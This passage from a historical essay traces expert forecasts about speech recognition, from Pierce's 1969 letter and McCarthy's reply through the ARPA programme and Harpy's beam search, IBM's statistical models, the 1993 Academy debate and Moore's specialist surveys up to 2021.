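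Pierce considered limited uses separately. He estimated that recognisers had reached 95% accuracy with small vocabularies and few speakers, and somewhat higher accuracy with one speaker, but he saw no economically sound use for them. People already communicated with computers quite well through keyboards, punched cards and screens. He thought talking to a computer would be like driving a car with reins and the commands people shout at horses.

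### The attack on the field

The rest of Pierce's letter was about the people doing the work. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of the engineer who led IBM's speech group, quotes much of it. Pierce compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline or extracting gold from the sea, and wrote that "to sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour". He said most researchers in the field behaved "like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers".

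None of this bears on whether a machine can recognise speech, since dishonest people can work on a solvable problem. But Pierce also complained about the field's methods, and that complaint does not depend on anyone's motives. He wrote that a typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and nobody learned anything definite from it. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment". This was probably the most useful criticism in the letter, because researchers could act on it.

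According to Furui, Bell Labs stopped its research on speech recognition after the letter and resumed it only several years later, when a researcher named Itakura came from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Liberman considers the letter even more devastating than the translation report, and writes that the two halted most American research in both fields. That seems too strong for speech, since the largest American speech programme up to then began only two years after the letter.

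### McCarthy's draft reply

John McCarthy drafted a reply to Pierce in November 1969. The draft is unfinished, with gaps where Pierce's job title and the name of his committee should go. McCarthy opened by saying he was answering more out of respect for Pierce's position among the people who fund research than because of Pierce's arguments.

McCarthy dealt briefly with some of Pierce's points. He saw nothing to answer in the charge that researchers were chasing glamour and money, because Pierce had offered no evidence for it. He agreed that a program with no understanding can fool some people some of the time. He disagreed with Pierce about the value of talking to computers, because most people speak four to ten times as fast as they type.

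On the central argument McCarthy conceded a good deal. He accepted that speakers often leave out sounds that are nominally present, and that typing what someone said in standard English often requires understanding it. Then he listed four mitigating circumstances:

- It was not yet clear how much spoken English a machine could transcribe from phonetic and grammatical clues alone.
- A machine might be able to write down the sounds a person actually made, in a form that people could read and other programs could process further.
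- When someone is talking to a computer, the program may have all the restrictions on what makes sense that a human listener would have.
- Research on the meaning of English was making progress, though even more slowly than speech recognition, and researchers could connect the two later.

The first and last of these were hopes. The third was a real answer, although it did not contradict anything Pierce had written. A person who plays chess against a computer by voice will normally name a legal move, and the computer can list the legal moves. In chess, it can therefore guess what was said as well as a person can, without general knowledge of the world.

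McCarthy maintained that most of the researchers were seriously learning about speech, though he admitted he had not done a survey. They were also learning to write procedures that work in very complex circumstances, which he counted as a gain for computer science. He conceded that their results were often obscure, and often through the experimenters' own fault. Computer science was a young experimental field that had not yet settled what a good experiment was.

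His own forecast was modest. Programs on a PDP-10 computer could recognise a vocabulary of 100 words in real time with 95% accuracy, which he called "not good enough". He wrote that with machines ten times as powerful, a screen showing users the program's interpretation of their speech, and a few more years of improvement, "economically useful results may be achieved" in limited settings, such as giving commands to a shared computer. This forecast is impossible to score because he wrote "may" and gave no date.

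McCarthy ended by calling it disingenuous of Pierce to present the letter as an appeal to researchers. McCarthy said Pierce had already stopped speech recognition work at his own laboratory and was writing in a style aimed at the people who funded it elsewhere. He also called the translation report a "hatchet job" based on a study only slightly more scientific than the letter.

### A forecast with a pass mark

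The American military's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) was interested in speech because it is fast and leaves the hands free. It asked a group of specialists whether they could in three years build a system that had a 10,000-word vocabulary and could handle noisy input from any number of speakers. Woods, a member of the group, recalled that after a couple of days they said no, but thought they had a good chance of meeting a smaller set of objectives in five years.

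Allen Newell chaired the group, which included Licklider. Both men had put their names to predictions that failed, Newell to the 1957 forecasts he shared with Herbert Simon and Licklider to the one about speech recognition by 1965. The forecast they helped to write in May 1971 was much more cautious. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an unsigned online history, quotes the group as giving the final specifications "a reasonable chance of success" in five years, and elsewhere a "moderate" one. By 1976, the system had to accept connected speech, without pauses between words, and make fewer than 10% semantic errors. It would have a vocabulary of 1,000 words, a "highly artificial" grammar and a narrow task such as looking things up in a database.

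This forecast nearly met the standard for a scorable forecast, though its probability was only rough. The target counted semantic errors, so a system could mishear words and still pass. The group also wanted shared public data so that outsiders could compare systems and see why they failed. This addressed Pierce's complaint about method but not his argument about native speakers.

The programme cost $15 million, according to IEEE. The main contractors were Carnegie-Mellon University, BBN and the System Development Corporation (SDC), which worked with the Stanford Research Institute. Reddy, who led the work at Carnegie-Mellon, describes the systems built there in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*. He estimated that a designer faced between a million and a hundred million combinations of choices, and said that nobody could judge one choice without a complete system around it.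 His group therefore built a series of systems that it expected to throw away.

### Hearsay-I and Dragon

Hearsay-I, which the group demonstrated in June 1972, divided the work among three modules that handled sounds, grammar and meaning. They communicated through a shared store of guesses called a blackboard. One module would propose a word, the others would test it, and the program would extend whichever partial sentence currently rated best. It could start from a word identified with fairly high confidence and work outwards in both directions. When the task was chess, the meaning module could use the position on the board to reject early any partial sentence that made no sense there.

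Hearsay-I's accuracy depended heavily on the task. It got 45% of words and 69% of sentences wrong over a range of tasks, but only 7% of words and 21% of sentences on chess, for which the group had trained it carefully.

James Baker built Dragon, which he first demonstrated in April 1974, as a single network instead of separate modules. The network combined the pronunciations, the grammar and the limits of the task, and each path through it from start to finish was one way of pronouncing one permitted sentence. It was a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that treats speech as the observed output of a hidden sequence of states. Dragon processed the sound from beginning to end and considered every path at once. When two partial paths reached the same point, it kept only the better one, because whatever came next would affect both equally. The search was therefore guaranteed to find the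 path with the best overall match.

Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong across a wide variety of tasks. It was more accurate than Hearsay-I but five to ten times slower, because most of the paths it followed were hopeless.

### Harpy and beam search

To design Harpy, Bruce Lowerre and Reddy examined which choices had made the two earlier systems work. They kept Dragon's single network but dropped the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Dragon had followed every path through the network, but Harpy kept only the best path at each step and those that scored nearly as well, a group called the beam.

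A tiny example shows how this works. Suppose a robot accepts only five sentences: "let me in", "let me out", "get the mug", "get the rug" and "set the table". Someone says "get the mug" but slurs the first word. Each word gets a penalty for fitting the sound badly, and the penalties add up along a path. The search drops any path whose total is more than 3 above the best total at that stage. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

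| Stage | Path | Penalty for new word | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | let | 2 | 2 | keep |
| 1 | get | 3 | 3 | keep |
| 1 | set | 9 | 9 | drop |
| 2 | let me | 7 | 9 | drop |
| 2 | get the | 1 | 4 | keep |
| 3 | get the mug | 1 | 5 | choose |
| 3 | get the rug | 2 | 6 | second best |

After one word "let" is ahead, so a program that kept only the best candidate at each stage would wrongly choose a sentence beginning with "let". The beam search keeps "get" as a candidate until the next word decides between them, so the program never has to go back. It matches seven words against the sound, where a search of every path would match eleven. In a network with thousands of states, the saving is very large. Harpy worked with much smaller units than words. It cut the sound into segments averaging about 50 milliseconds and compared each with 98 stored templates.

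The search's speed made it less reliable. If the speaker had said "set the table" and slurred "set" badly enough, the search would have dropped the right answer at the first stage and could not have recovered it. If someone asks this robot to get the jug, it will recognize the request as "get the mug", because its network has no path for "jug".

Reddy's group developed Hearsay-II in the same years to try to avoid that second problem. It kept the blackboard, but each source of knowledge now ran on its own, starting whenever something relevant appeared. The blackboard stored competing guesses at several levels, from pieces of sound up to whole phrases, with links showing which guesses supported which. The designers wanted the system to respond sensibly even when the speaker strayed outside the expected grammar or it had recognised only part of a sentence. That is closer to what people do, but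 Hearsay-II was slower and less accurate than Harpy.

### The results in 1976

Carnegie-Mellon demonstrated Harpy in September 1976 on a task of retrieving documents. The details of the test come from Reddy and KubeDojo.

| | 1971 target | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Speakers | Many, cooperative | Three men and two women |
| Tuning to each speaker | Slight | 20 to 30 sentences |
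| Setting | Quiet room, good microphone | Computer terminal room, close-talking microphone |
| Instructions per second of speech | About 300 million | About 28 million |
| Semantic error rate | Under 10% | 5% |

The target was to run in "a few times real time", and the study group had assumed a machine capable of 100 million instructions per second. Harpy took 80 seconds to process each second of speech, but it ran on a machine capable of only 0.35 million. On the assumed machine it would have needed about 0.28 seconds, which is within the target.

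Two other results in the table match their targets less clearly. Five speakers are hardly "many", and later accounts disagree about whether 20 to 30 training sentences counted as slight tuning. The tuning did help. On a separate task, recognising strings of digits, Harpy's error rate was 2%, but it rose to 7% when the system used the same templates for 20 speakers, and to as much as 11% over the telephone.

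Harpy's word error rate on the main task was 3%, and the programme's steering committee credited it with getting 91% of sentences right. These figures are compatible with a 5% semantic error rate. If they describe the same test, 9 sentences in 100 contained at least one wrong word but only 5 led to the wrong response, presumably because the errors in the other 4 made no difference to the request. Harpy's mistakes also probably came in clusters, since independent errors at a 3% word error rate would have put a mistake in about 17% of six-word sentences. A system that must choose a complete permitted sentence will often get several words wrong together when it chooses the wrong one.

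Hearsay-II showed the same gap between words and meaning more clearly. With a more complex grammar, it got the words wrong in 42% of sentences but the meaning wrong in only 26%. With the simple grammar that Harpy used, both figures were about 16%. Reddy describes its accuracy as similar to Harpy's. That is generous, because Hearsay-II's semantic error rate was three times as high and the group had tested it on about 100 utterances from its own training data.

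IEEE gives the final accuracies as 95% for Harpy, 74% for Hearsay-II, 44% for BBN's system and 24% for SDC's. The ranking slightly understates Hearsay-II's performance, since its 74% comes from the harder grammar, but only Harpy met the target.

### Did the forecast come true?

Reddy called the programme one of the few cases in AI research where a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget. He had sat on the group that set the target and then led the team that met it, so he was not a neutral judge. But the target was public and did not change in 1976, and the group had included the artificial grammar and the narrow task in it from the start. The prediction was far more specific than Simon's predictions for 1967 and came much closer to what happened.

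The main objection is that the grammar did most of the work. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalled that ARPA had declared the project a success because it "met its goals", and he put those words in quotation marks. His group at IBM had watched the programme from outside while working on a different artificial language, and had developed a measure of difficulty called perplexity:

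perplexity = 2^H

Here H is the average uncertainty about the next word, in bits. A perplexity of 2 means that the next word is about as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely words, however large the vocabulary is. Jelinek put the perplexity of the ARPA grammar at 2 and that of IBM's at 7. Over six words, the ARPA figure is equivalent to 64 equally likely sentences and the IBM figure to about 118,000. With 1,011 words and no grammar, there would be about a billion billion.

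ARPA's contractors had described their grammars by the average number of words that could come next, which they called the branching factor. Jelinek considered this a false measure. Suppose a sentence has ten positions, of which nine allow only one word and the tenth allows a hundred. The average is 10.9 words, which suggests a difficult task, but the perplexity is only about 1.6 because the recogniser has nothing to decide at nine of the positions.

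The figure of 2 is uncertain. Jelinek attached it to Resource Management, a language of naval queries that dates from about 1985, whereas Harpy's task was to retrieve documents. He may have confused the two programmes after more than thirty years. He also called Dragon clearly the best of the recognisers, which the scores do not seem to support, although Dragon's statistical method outlasted Harpy's. The general objection does not depend on the exact number. Vocabulary size made the task sound much harder than it was, and a user who departed from the permitted sentences got nothing useful.

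I count the forecast as correct.

The specialists of 1971 said what they would build and by when, and one of the teams built it. But the result is weak evidence against Pierce. He had denied that a machine could type whatever anyone said unless it had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language, and Harpy could not type whatever anyone said. It succeeded under McCarthy's third circumstance, where the program knew in advance everything the speaker might sensibly say. Harpy also did not resolve Pierce's doubts about the economics, since Carnegie-Mellon estimated that it cost about five dollars per sentence.

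There was also no obvious route from Harpy to the 10,000 words ARPA had first asked for. Reddy acknowledged that its network needed a lot of memory and would not extend easily to very large vocabularies or more complex grammars. He did not consider this insurmountable, and his group was already working on a version that kept most of the network on disk.

Despite Harpy's success, ARPA did not pay for a follow-up on the same scale. At the workshop in November 1975, ten months before the demonstration, Major Carlstrom of ARPA had already told researchers and other government agencies that funding was reaching "a very strained point". He said the programme would end in another year and ARPA would probably find it hard to keep spending as much as before. He hoped that other agencies would say what they planned to contribute. Harpy's limitations therefore cannot have been the original reason for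 the cuts. The agency, by then called DARPA, started a new speech-recognition programme under Charles Wayne in 1986, according to Liberman.

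## Statistical speech recognition and the doubt that it could lead to understanding, 1976 to 2010

While ARPA's contractors tried to combine sound, grammar and meaning, a group at IBM worked on recognition alone. Jelinek, who took over the group in 1972, recalled that IBM pursued speech recognition because it feared that customers would one day need no more computing power, and someone suggested that recognizing speech would use a lot of it. Only four of the group's early members knew anything about speech.

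Their first task was to recognise nonsense sentences, such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol". An artificial grammar generated the sentences at random, and people read them aloud in a soundproofed room. The knowledge of the world that Bar-Hillel and Pierce thought essential would have been useless for this task, so the recogniser had to rely on the sound and the probabilities of the words.

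### How the method works

Jelinek came from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. His group treated the speaker's words as a message and the sound as a garbled version of it. The recogniser then follows one rule:

choose the word sequence W that maximises P(sound | W) × P(W)

P(sound | W) is the probability of hearing this sound if the speaker said W, and P(W) is the prior probability that a speaker would say W. By Bayes' theorem, their product is proportional to the probability that the speaker said W, given the sound. IBM called the model that estimates P(sound | W) the acoustic model and the model that estimates P(W) the language model. Both names are still used.

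The acoustic model was a hidden Markov model, the kind James Baker had used in Dragon. IBM's system first replaced each hundredth of a second of speech with one of 200 symbols. The model represented a word as a chain of states, with a few states for each speech sound. At each step, it either stayed in the same state or moved on, and it produced one of the symbols. The probabilities depended only on the current state.

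Suppose the state for the vowel in "no" has an 80% chance of repeating. The vowel will then last five steps on average, or a twentieth of a second, but the model allows for a speaker who drags it out. A training algorithm estimates all the probabilities from recordings and their transcripts, so nobody has to write down what the vowel sounds like or mark where it starts.

A speech sound changes with the sounds before and after it, so IBM switched to a separate model for each sound in each such context. With about 50 sounds, there are 125,000 possible models, far too many to train. *White Paper on Spoken Language Systems* (1989), by Makhoul, Jelinek and colleagues, reported that half an hour of one speaker's training data contained 2,524 of these combinations. Only 75 occurred more than 50 times, and a reliable model needs about 50 examples. IBM dealt with the shortage by grouping similar contexts.

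The language model was an n-gram model, which assumes that the probability of a word depends only on the n − 1 words before it. IBM used trigrams, so n was 3:

P(w1, w2, …, wk) ≈ P(w1, w2) × P(w3 | w1, w2) × P(w4 | w2, w3) × …

The estimates come from counting words in a large body of text. If "how to" occurs 1,000 times and "recognize" follows it once, the estimated probability of "recognize" after "how to" is 0.001.

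The old pun about wrecking a nice beach shows how the two factors work together. Someone says "how to recognize speech", but the sound happens to fit "how to wreck a nice beach" three times as well. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Words after "how to" | Trigram probabilities | P(W) | Fit with the sound | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recognize speech | 0.001 × 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
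| wreck a nice beach | 0.0002 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.005 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.03 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The language model gives "recognize speech" a probability 20,000 times that of the phrase about wrecking a beach. This easily outweighs the evidence from the sound, so the recogniser gets "recognize speech" right without knowing what speech or a beach is. When someone really is talking about wrecking a beach, the recogniser gets it wrong unless the sound fits that phrase more than 20,000 times better than it fits "recognize speech".

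A phrase that never occurs in the training text causes a worse problem, because its estimated probability is zero and the recogniser can never choose it. Jelinek's group solved this by mixing the trigram estimate with estimates from shorter sequences:

P(w3 | w1, w2) = λ3 × f(w3 | w1, w2) + λ2 × f(w3 | w2) + λ1 × f(w3)

Here f is the frequency in the training text, and the three weights add up to 1. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the text never contains "to wreck a". If "a" follows "wreck" 20% of the time and makes up 2% of all words, the estimate is 0 + 0.06 + 0.002 = 0.062.

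Experts had good reasons to think that this was far too crude. In *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (2014), Xuedong Huang, James Baker and Reddy recall that linguists knew no natural language would fit even a much richer type of grammar, and that AI experts doubted so simple a model could represent higher-level knowledge. After "the keys to the old cupboard", a trigram model uses only the last two words, so it will probably predict "is" instead of "are". Reddy and his co-authors reply that a designer can use a Markov model without believing that language is a Markov process. The model is an approximation, which the designer can improve by including more of the past in each state.

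In about 1978 the IBM group gave up artificial grammars and began work on Tangora, named after a typist who had managed 147 words a minute. Tangora transcribed dictated sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Jelinek had promised management that it would run in essentially real time by 1984, and it did. Users had to pause between words and train the system to recognize their speech.

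Tangora fell well short of the general typewriter that Pierce had called impossible without a native speaker's intelligence. But its counts of three-word sequences captured some of what a native speaker knows about which words go together, even though the system had practically no intelligence. Tangora was stronger evidence against Pierce than Harpy had been, because its users were not limited to a list of permitted sentences.

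### Jelinek's remark about linguists

Jelinek became famous for saying that his system improved whenever he fired a linguist. The speech researcher Roger Moore dates the remark to a 1985 workshop: "Every time we fire a phonetician/linguist, the performance of our system goes up". *very sad news* (2010), a blog post written after Jelinek's death, quotes a milder version from a standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin, who date it to December 1988: "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up". Cox (2010), in *Outsiders' views of the value of linguistics*, notes that Jelinek's slides from 2004 appear to cite a 1988 talk on evaluating grammars. He may well have made the remark more than once.

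Jelinek probably didn't fire anyone. *very sad news* reports that he more or less denied it in a 2009 speech. According to the published text of the speech, the group's three linguists were on temporary transfer from another IBM department and returned to it around the time work on Tangora began. One of them had told the others not to worry about the language model because he would "just make a little grammar", but he never made it.

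Jelinek's group was still "sure" that a grammatical approach would beat trigrams, and in 1987 it paid the University of Lancaster to mark the grammatical structure of a large collection of sentences. The group wanted native speakers rather than linguists to do the work, because it valued quantity over expert judgement. It also tried using the parts of speech of the preceding words to improve its predictions, but this didn't help. The joke was about a real disappointment, because linguists' knowledge did not reduce the error rate in the forms the group tried.

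Some opponents of statistical methods were just as dismissive. When the IBM group submitted its first results on statistical translation to a conference in 1988, an anonymous reviewer wrote that the field had recognised the approach as mistaken by 1950 and that "the crude force of computers is not science".

### The promises of the 1980s

Optimism about AI returned in the 1980s, mostly about expert systems. These were commercial programs that applied rules collected from specialists to narrow problems such as diagnosing faults. Their promoters promised savings for business, and few forecast human-level AI. Spoken language was a secondary goal of the two best-known government programmes.

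In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers for logical inference. Its planners hoped people would eventually use these machines by talking to them in ordinary language. The project produced parallel computers and software for logic programming, but no machine that ordinary users could talk to this way.

Under its Strategic Computing programme, which began in 1983, DARPA was interested in speech for fighter cockpits and battle management. One of the agency's speech projects, "Multiple Knowledge Sources for Speech Recognition", ran at BBN from April 1985 to July 1989. Its aim, much the same as the 1971 study group's, was to coordinate those sources in deciding what a speaker had said.

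Reddy had made a more specific prediction in 1976, that a connected-speech system could be built for $20,000 within ten years. He and his co-authors later conceded that it took longer, though such systems eventually cost far less. In 1987 his laboratory at Carnegie Mellon produced Sphinx, which recognised continuous speech with a large vocabulary and did not need training for each user. The key was to train the hidden Markov models on speech from many people.

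The 1989 white paper gives the clearest account of what the field thought it could achieve. Its five authors came from BBN, IBM, Bell Labs, MIT and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

| | State of the art in 1989 | Thought likely by about 1999 | Long-term goal, undated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing continuous speech | Word error rate of 5 to 10% with 1,000 words | About a fifth of that rate | 1% or less on natural speech with 50,000 words or more |
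| Understanding | Limited database queries | Limited understanding in interactive uses | At least 95% of a user's sentences |

These systems did something much harder than Harpy had done. DARPA's 1,000-word naval task had a perplexity of 60 with its standard grammar, so recognizing a six-word sentence was like choosing among 47 billion equally likely ones. (Jelinek later gave a perplexity of 2 for the same task, although he may have meant a stricter grammar.) But a cockpit system would have to get more than 98% of words right despite noise and stress, and most of the published results came from fairly controlled conditions.

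The forecast for 1999 turned out to be reasonable. Its main prediction was that large-vocabulary recognition of continuous speech would be good enough for some everyday applications. In 1997 Dragon Systems, which Baker had co-founded, released NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program that let users speak without pausing between words. Lippmann (1997) reported vocabularies of more than 65,000 words and nearly real-time response, but commercial success in only a few constrained areas.

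Progress in understanding was harder to plan for. Makhoul and colleagues wrote that recognition has a well-defined input and output, so a computer can learn from examples and anyone can count its mistakes. For understanding, there was no agreed way to write down what a sentence meant. People had to write the rules by hand, and nobody had tested the resulting systems rigorously. Their white paper called this arguably a major barrier to advanced spoken-language systems, even though they had mostly worked on recognition.

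Other researchers had similar doubts. *A Perspective on Speech Recognition* (1990), from Bell Labs, stated that speech understanding at human levels "still eludes us", while commercial equipment could recognise digits from any speaker over the telephone. Victor Zue, in *From Signals to Symbols to Meaning*, argued that success in recognition would depend on understanding how people communicate by speech. Zue had also co-written the white paper, so a researcher could be enthusiastic about the statistical method and still doubt where it would lead.

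### The dispute at the National Academy of Sciences

The doubts came into the open at a colloquium that the US National Academy of Sciences held in 1993. Its papers appeared as a book in 1994 and in the academy's journal in 1995. Stephen Levinson of Bell Labs, who chaired the session on advanced recognition, asked the speakers to compare their best laboratory systems with people. In *Speech Recognition Technology*, he reports that opinion was "sharply divided". The speakers and many of the participants held that:

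- the best systems made only about ten times as many errors as people do;
- systems that reached human performance would closely resemble the existing ones;
- the technology was already commercially viable.

The optimists could point to recent progress. Makhoul and Schwartz (1995), in *State of the art in continuous speech recognition*, reported that word error rates had fallen more than fivefold in a decade. At that pace, a tenfold gap would close in about 14 years, by 2007.

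Levinson and a few supporters rejected the first two claims. He objected especially to John Makhoul's description of recent progress as a "paradigm shift", and answered with an analogy from astronomy. Ptolemy's system, which put the earth at the centre, predicted the positions of the planets quite accurately, and astronomers could always improve it by adding more circles. But it didn't explain the forces that moved the planets. Newton's mechanics did, and the positions could be worked out from the forces. Levinson thought transcription was like computing positions. He believed a real revolution would make meaning the central problem, and that the words would "fall out" of a system that could extract it.

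Levinson did not think that existing research on speech understanding qualified, because it used meaning mainly to improve the transcript. He also distrusted comparisons between people and machines on the standard test of the time, in which users asked for airline information. Some participants thought that people were hardly better than the best programs at this task. Levinson doubted this and said that researchers had ended up tailoring the task to what their systems could do.

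Tests published three years after the colloquium supported the optimists' estimate of the gap, or a slightly larger one. Deshmukh (1996) found that people were at least ten times better than the best machines on two of ARPA's standard test sets, and that noise, a different microphone or fast speech affected people much less than machines. But the finding about noise also supports Levinson, since a tenfold gap in good conditions would be larger on a noisy street. The analogy with Ptolemy is weaker. It shows that a method can improve for a long time and still be fundamentally wrong, but gives no reason to think statistical recognition was such a method.

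Besides saying that a revolution was necessary, Levinson predicted that improvements would be "painfully slow" at first, but that recognition at human levels would be everywhere in 40 to 50 years, between 2033 and 2043. He based this on how technology forecasts usually go wrong, which is a simple form of the outside view, forecasting from the record of similar cases. He wrote that experts tend to expect too much in the near term and too little in the long term. His example was John von Neumann and other computing pioneers of the early 1950s, who foresaw time sharing and large memories but thought they would come immediately, and who never imagined how large the market would become. One example does not establish this pattern, let alone a figure of 40 to 50 years. Levinson called his view a minority opinion and allowed that the majority might be right. He recommended only that some of the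 research effort go to meaning.

Levinson was gloomier about a machine that could converse. In *Speech Technology in the Year 2001*, another chapter from the colloquium, written with Frank Fallside, he wrote that building a machine with human-like linguistic abilities was "tantamount to simulating the human mind". This amounts to calling the problem AI-complete, though he didn't use the term. Fallside had died shortly after the meeting, and Levinson wrote that Fallside would never see a machine indistinguishable from a person in spoken communication, and that the same was "most likely true" of the other participants. Someone who was 35 at the colloquium would be 85 in 2043, so this puts the machine roughly in the middle of the century or later.

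That is a long way off, but not hundreds of years, and Levinson believed the problem had a solution. He and Fallside had each suggested that a machine should learn language as people do. Fallside proposed that it learn to listen and speak together, and Levinson proposed a robot with senses, a natural environment and a patient teacher. Levinson admitted that neither idea was feasible yet. The session's other speakers were more careful and gave no dates, though the session was titled "Technology in the Year 2001".

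### Fortner's essay and the replies

The tenfold gap had not closed by 2007, and in May 2010 the Seattle writer Robert Fortner argued in *Rest in Peas* that existing methods would never close it. Fortner (2010) claimed that the accuracy of speech recognition had "flat-lined" in 2001 at about 80%, while people managed as much as 98%, and that more data and faster computers had made no difference. He wrote that DARPA had moved its money elsewhere, that Microsoft no longer aimed at human-level recognition, and that almost nobody had noticed.

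Fortner took his data from the benchmark history of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. According to *Information Technology Measurement and Testing Activities at NIST*, the institute prepared standard sets of recordings, and developers ran their systems on them and sent back the results. This was probably the best long-run record available, but it could not support all of Fortner's conclusions. By his own account, NIST last tested conversational speech in 2002, so its figures could show about a year without progress. For later years, he cited a 2006 check by researchers at Carnegie Mellon, which he said found no change.

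Fortner also conflated different tasks. He wrote that commercial vocabularies had reached 20,000 words in 1987, but that recognition was still "90% wrong in 1993". The second figure presumably refers to conversation, because systems with 20,000 words already had an error rate of about 5% in 1989 when one trained speaker paused between words. Researchers kept moving to harder recordings as they did well on easier ones, so a tenfold gap could persist even while systems improved a good deal.

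Fortner's explanation for the plateau was better than his statistics. A recogniser favours common phrases. "Serve as the inspiration" is ten times more likely than "serve as the installation", so it will usually choose the first. But the meaning of a sentence often depends on one or two unusual words, which a recogniser tends to replace with common words that sound similar. More text could not cover every case either. In 2006 Google had published word counts from a trillion words, while one estimate put the number of possible sentences at 10⁵⁷⁰.

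Attempts to add meaning had not gone well either. Microsoft's MindNet, begun in 1991, built a network of words from dictionary definitions. In the sentence "The driver struck the ball", it could link "driver" and "ball" through golf and identify the driver as a club, though the sentence might instead describe a motorist crashing into a dance. Microsoft shelved the project in 2005. In 2009 a group of leading speech researchers proposed "cognition-derived recognition", based on how the brain processes language. Fortner took this as an admission that computers would need artificial intelligence before they could understand people.

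Fortner then argued that if speech recognition had stalled, the expected path to AI was missing a step, and there would be no "imminent arrival of artificial intelligence". Turing had suggested teaching a machine to understand and speak English as a way to make it intelligent, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had extrapolated from recognising print and speech to intelligent machines. Fortner's argument is valid against one route to AI, but the failure of one method to progress is weak evidence about methods that nobody has tried on a large scale.

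Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of SpeechCycle, called the essay "provocative, yet poorly informed" in Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*. He accepted that DARPA had cut some funding for dialogue systems in 2001, but explained that the money went to a large project for interpreting speech and text in several languages after the attacks of 11 September. He also thought a single figure for accuracy was meaningless, because commercial telephone systems averaged over 90 percent after tuning and reached the high 90s on constrained tasks. Pieraccini made his living from such systems, but his point about accuracy is plainly right.

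He did not dispute that recognisers were far from HAL, the talking computer in *2001*. He considered them imperfect tools, and compared calling the field dead for that reason to calling aeronautics dead because airliners cannot reach the moon. He added that "some smart kid from a university somewhere" might find a better recipe. Jelinek, who had more reason than most to defend the statistical method, had said in 2009 that the field was still "very far from solving the problems".

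In the Irish Times article *It isn't perfect but give voice recognition a fair hearing*, O'Brien observed that experts had disputed that speech recognition had stagnated, but that nobody seemed to have disputed that it was still far from *Star Trek*. Google's voicemail service had just transcribed a Monty Python line, "This parrot is no more", as "this carriages no more in Tennessee". O'Brien thought that rough transcripts were already useful and that Google was collecting callers' speech to improve its systems, but he wrote that speech recognition would "never compete" with the accuracy of professional medical and legal transcribers.

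People transcribe casual speech less accurately than either writer supposed. Xiong and six colleagues (2016) tested professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls. The transcribers got 5.9% of words wrong when strangers discussed a set topic and 11.3% when friends and relatives chatted, and the team's own system made slightly fewer errors on both. Fortner's 98% overestimated human accuracy on such calls, and the white paper's long-term goal of 1% error on natural speech was beyond what these professionals achieved.

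## Specialists who put dates on it, 1997 to 2021

Levinson's estimate of 2033 to 2043 was one engineer's opinion. In 1997, four years after the colloquium, Roger Moore began surveying the field. He gave twelve statements to people attending the workshop on Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding (ASRU), a meeting of leading speech researchers that IEEE holds every two years. They wrote the year they expected each statement to come true beside it, or an X for "never".

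Most of the statements described products, such as dictation software on more than half of new PCs, automatic captions throughout television and automatic transcripts of courts and parliaments. A few were less serious. In one, people stayed off work because they were hoarse from talking all day, and bought keyboards as an alternative. Another was that speech research was no longer needed.

Moore repeated the survey every six years and added new statements, but kept the first twelve unchanged so he could compare the answers. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) gives the results of all five surveys. The last two columns of the table show the median dates for the two statements about human-level performance.

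| Survey | Respondents | Median wait, all twelve statements | "Never", all twelve statements | Ten-minute phone conversation | Accuracy of a human transcriber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 13 years | 17% | 2050 | 2020 |
| 2003 | 105 | 17 years | 22% | 2050 | 2030 |
| 2009 | 127 | 19 years | 28% | 2050 | 2035 |
| 2015 | 61 | 10 years | 17% | 2035 | 2030 |
| 2021 | 21 | 9 years | 2% | 2030 | 2030 |

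In the statement about the phone, a person could talk to an automatic system for more than ten minutes without realising it isn't human. This resembles Turing's imitation game with speech and twice the time, except that the caller has no particular reason to be suspicious. Of the original twelve statements, this one comes closest to speech understanding. The statement about transcribers concerns only recognition.

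In 1997 the respondents expected the conversation to come 30 years after human-level transcription. The gap shrank to 15 years in 2009 and 5 in 2015, and by 2021 they gave both the same date. So the specialists at first treated conversation as a much harder problem than transcription, as Levinson had, but later stopped doing so.

### A date that kept moving

Between 1997 and 2009, the overall median moved from 2010 to 2028, an 18-year delay over 12 years. Moore (2011), in *Progress and prospects for speech technology*, concluded that the future appeared to be "generally no nearer than it has been in the past". Respondents also liked round numbers, and in 1997 and 2003 the most common answers were about ten years ahead. In 1997, one person answered every statement with "in 10 years", adding that this had been valid 25 years earlier and would stay valid for another 25.

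Some of this pessimism was about demand rather than the technology. The median date for automatic airline booking by telephone slipped from 2007 in the first survey to 2032 in the fourth, when 41% said it would never be the norm. Several respondents explained that people would rather book on the web. The participants in 1997 firmly expected most PCs to offer dictation but wondered how many people would use it. A date for widespread use is a forecast about customers as well as machines, so the two statements about human-level performance are better evidence of what specialists thought machines could do.

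Moore compiled the 1997 results during the meeting and presented them at a special session. The participants found them surprisingly negative and worried about how funding agencies might react. The organisers kept the results out of the open literature, and Moore published them eight years later, alongside the 2003 results.

Moore and Marxer explain that by 2003 the attendees felt more secure in voicing their opinions. But only 4% of the respondents that year put their names to their answers, compared with 22% in 1997. Moore (2005), in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*, described them as less willing to be associated with their views. Whatever the reason for the change of policy, these specialists were gloomier in an anonymous survey than they wanted their funders to know, which is a reason to be cautious about public forecasts from people who depend on grants.

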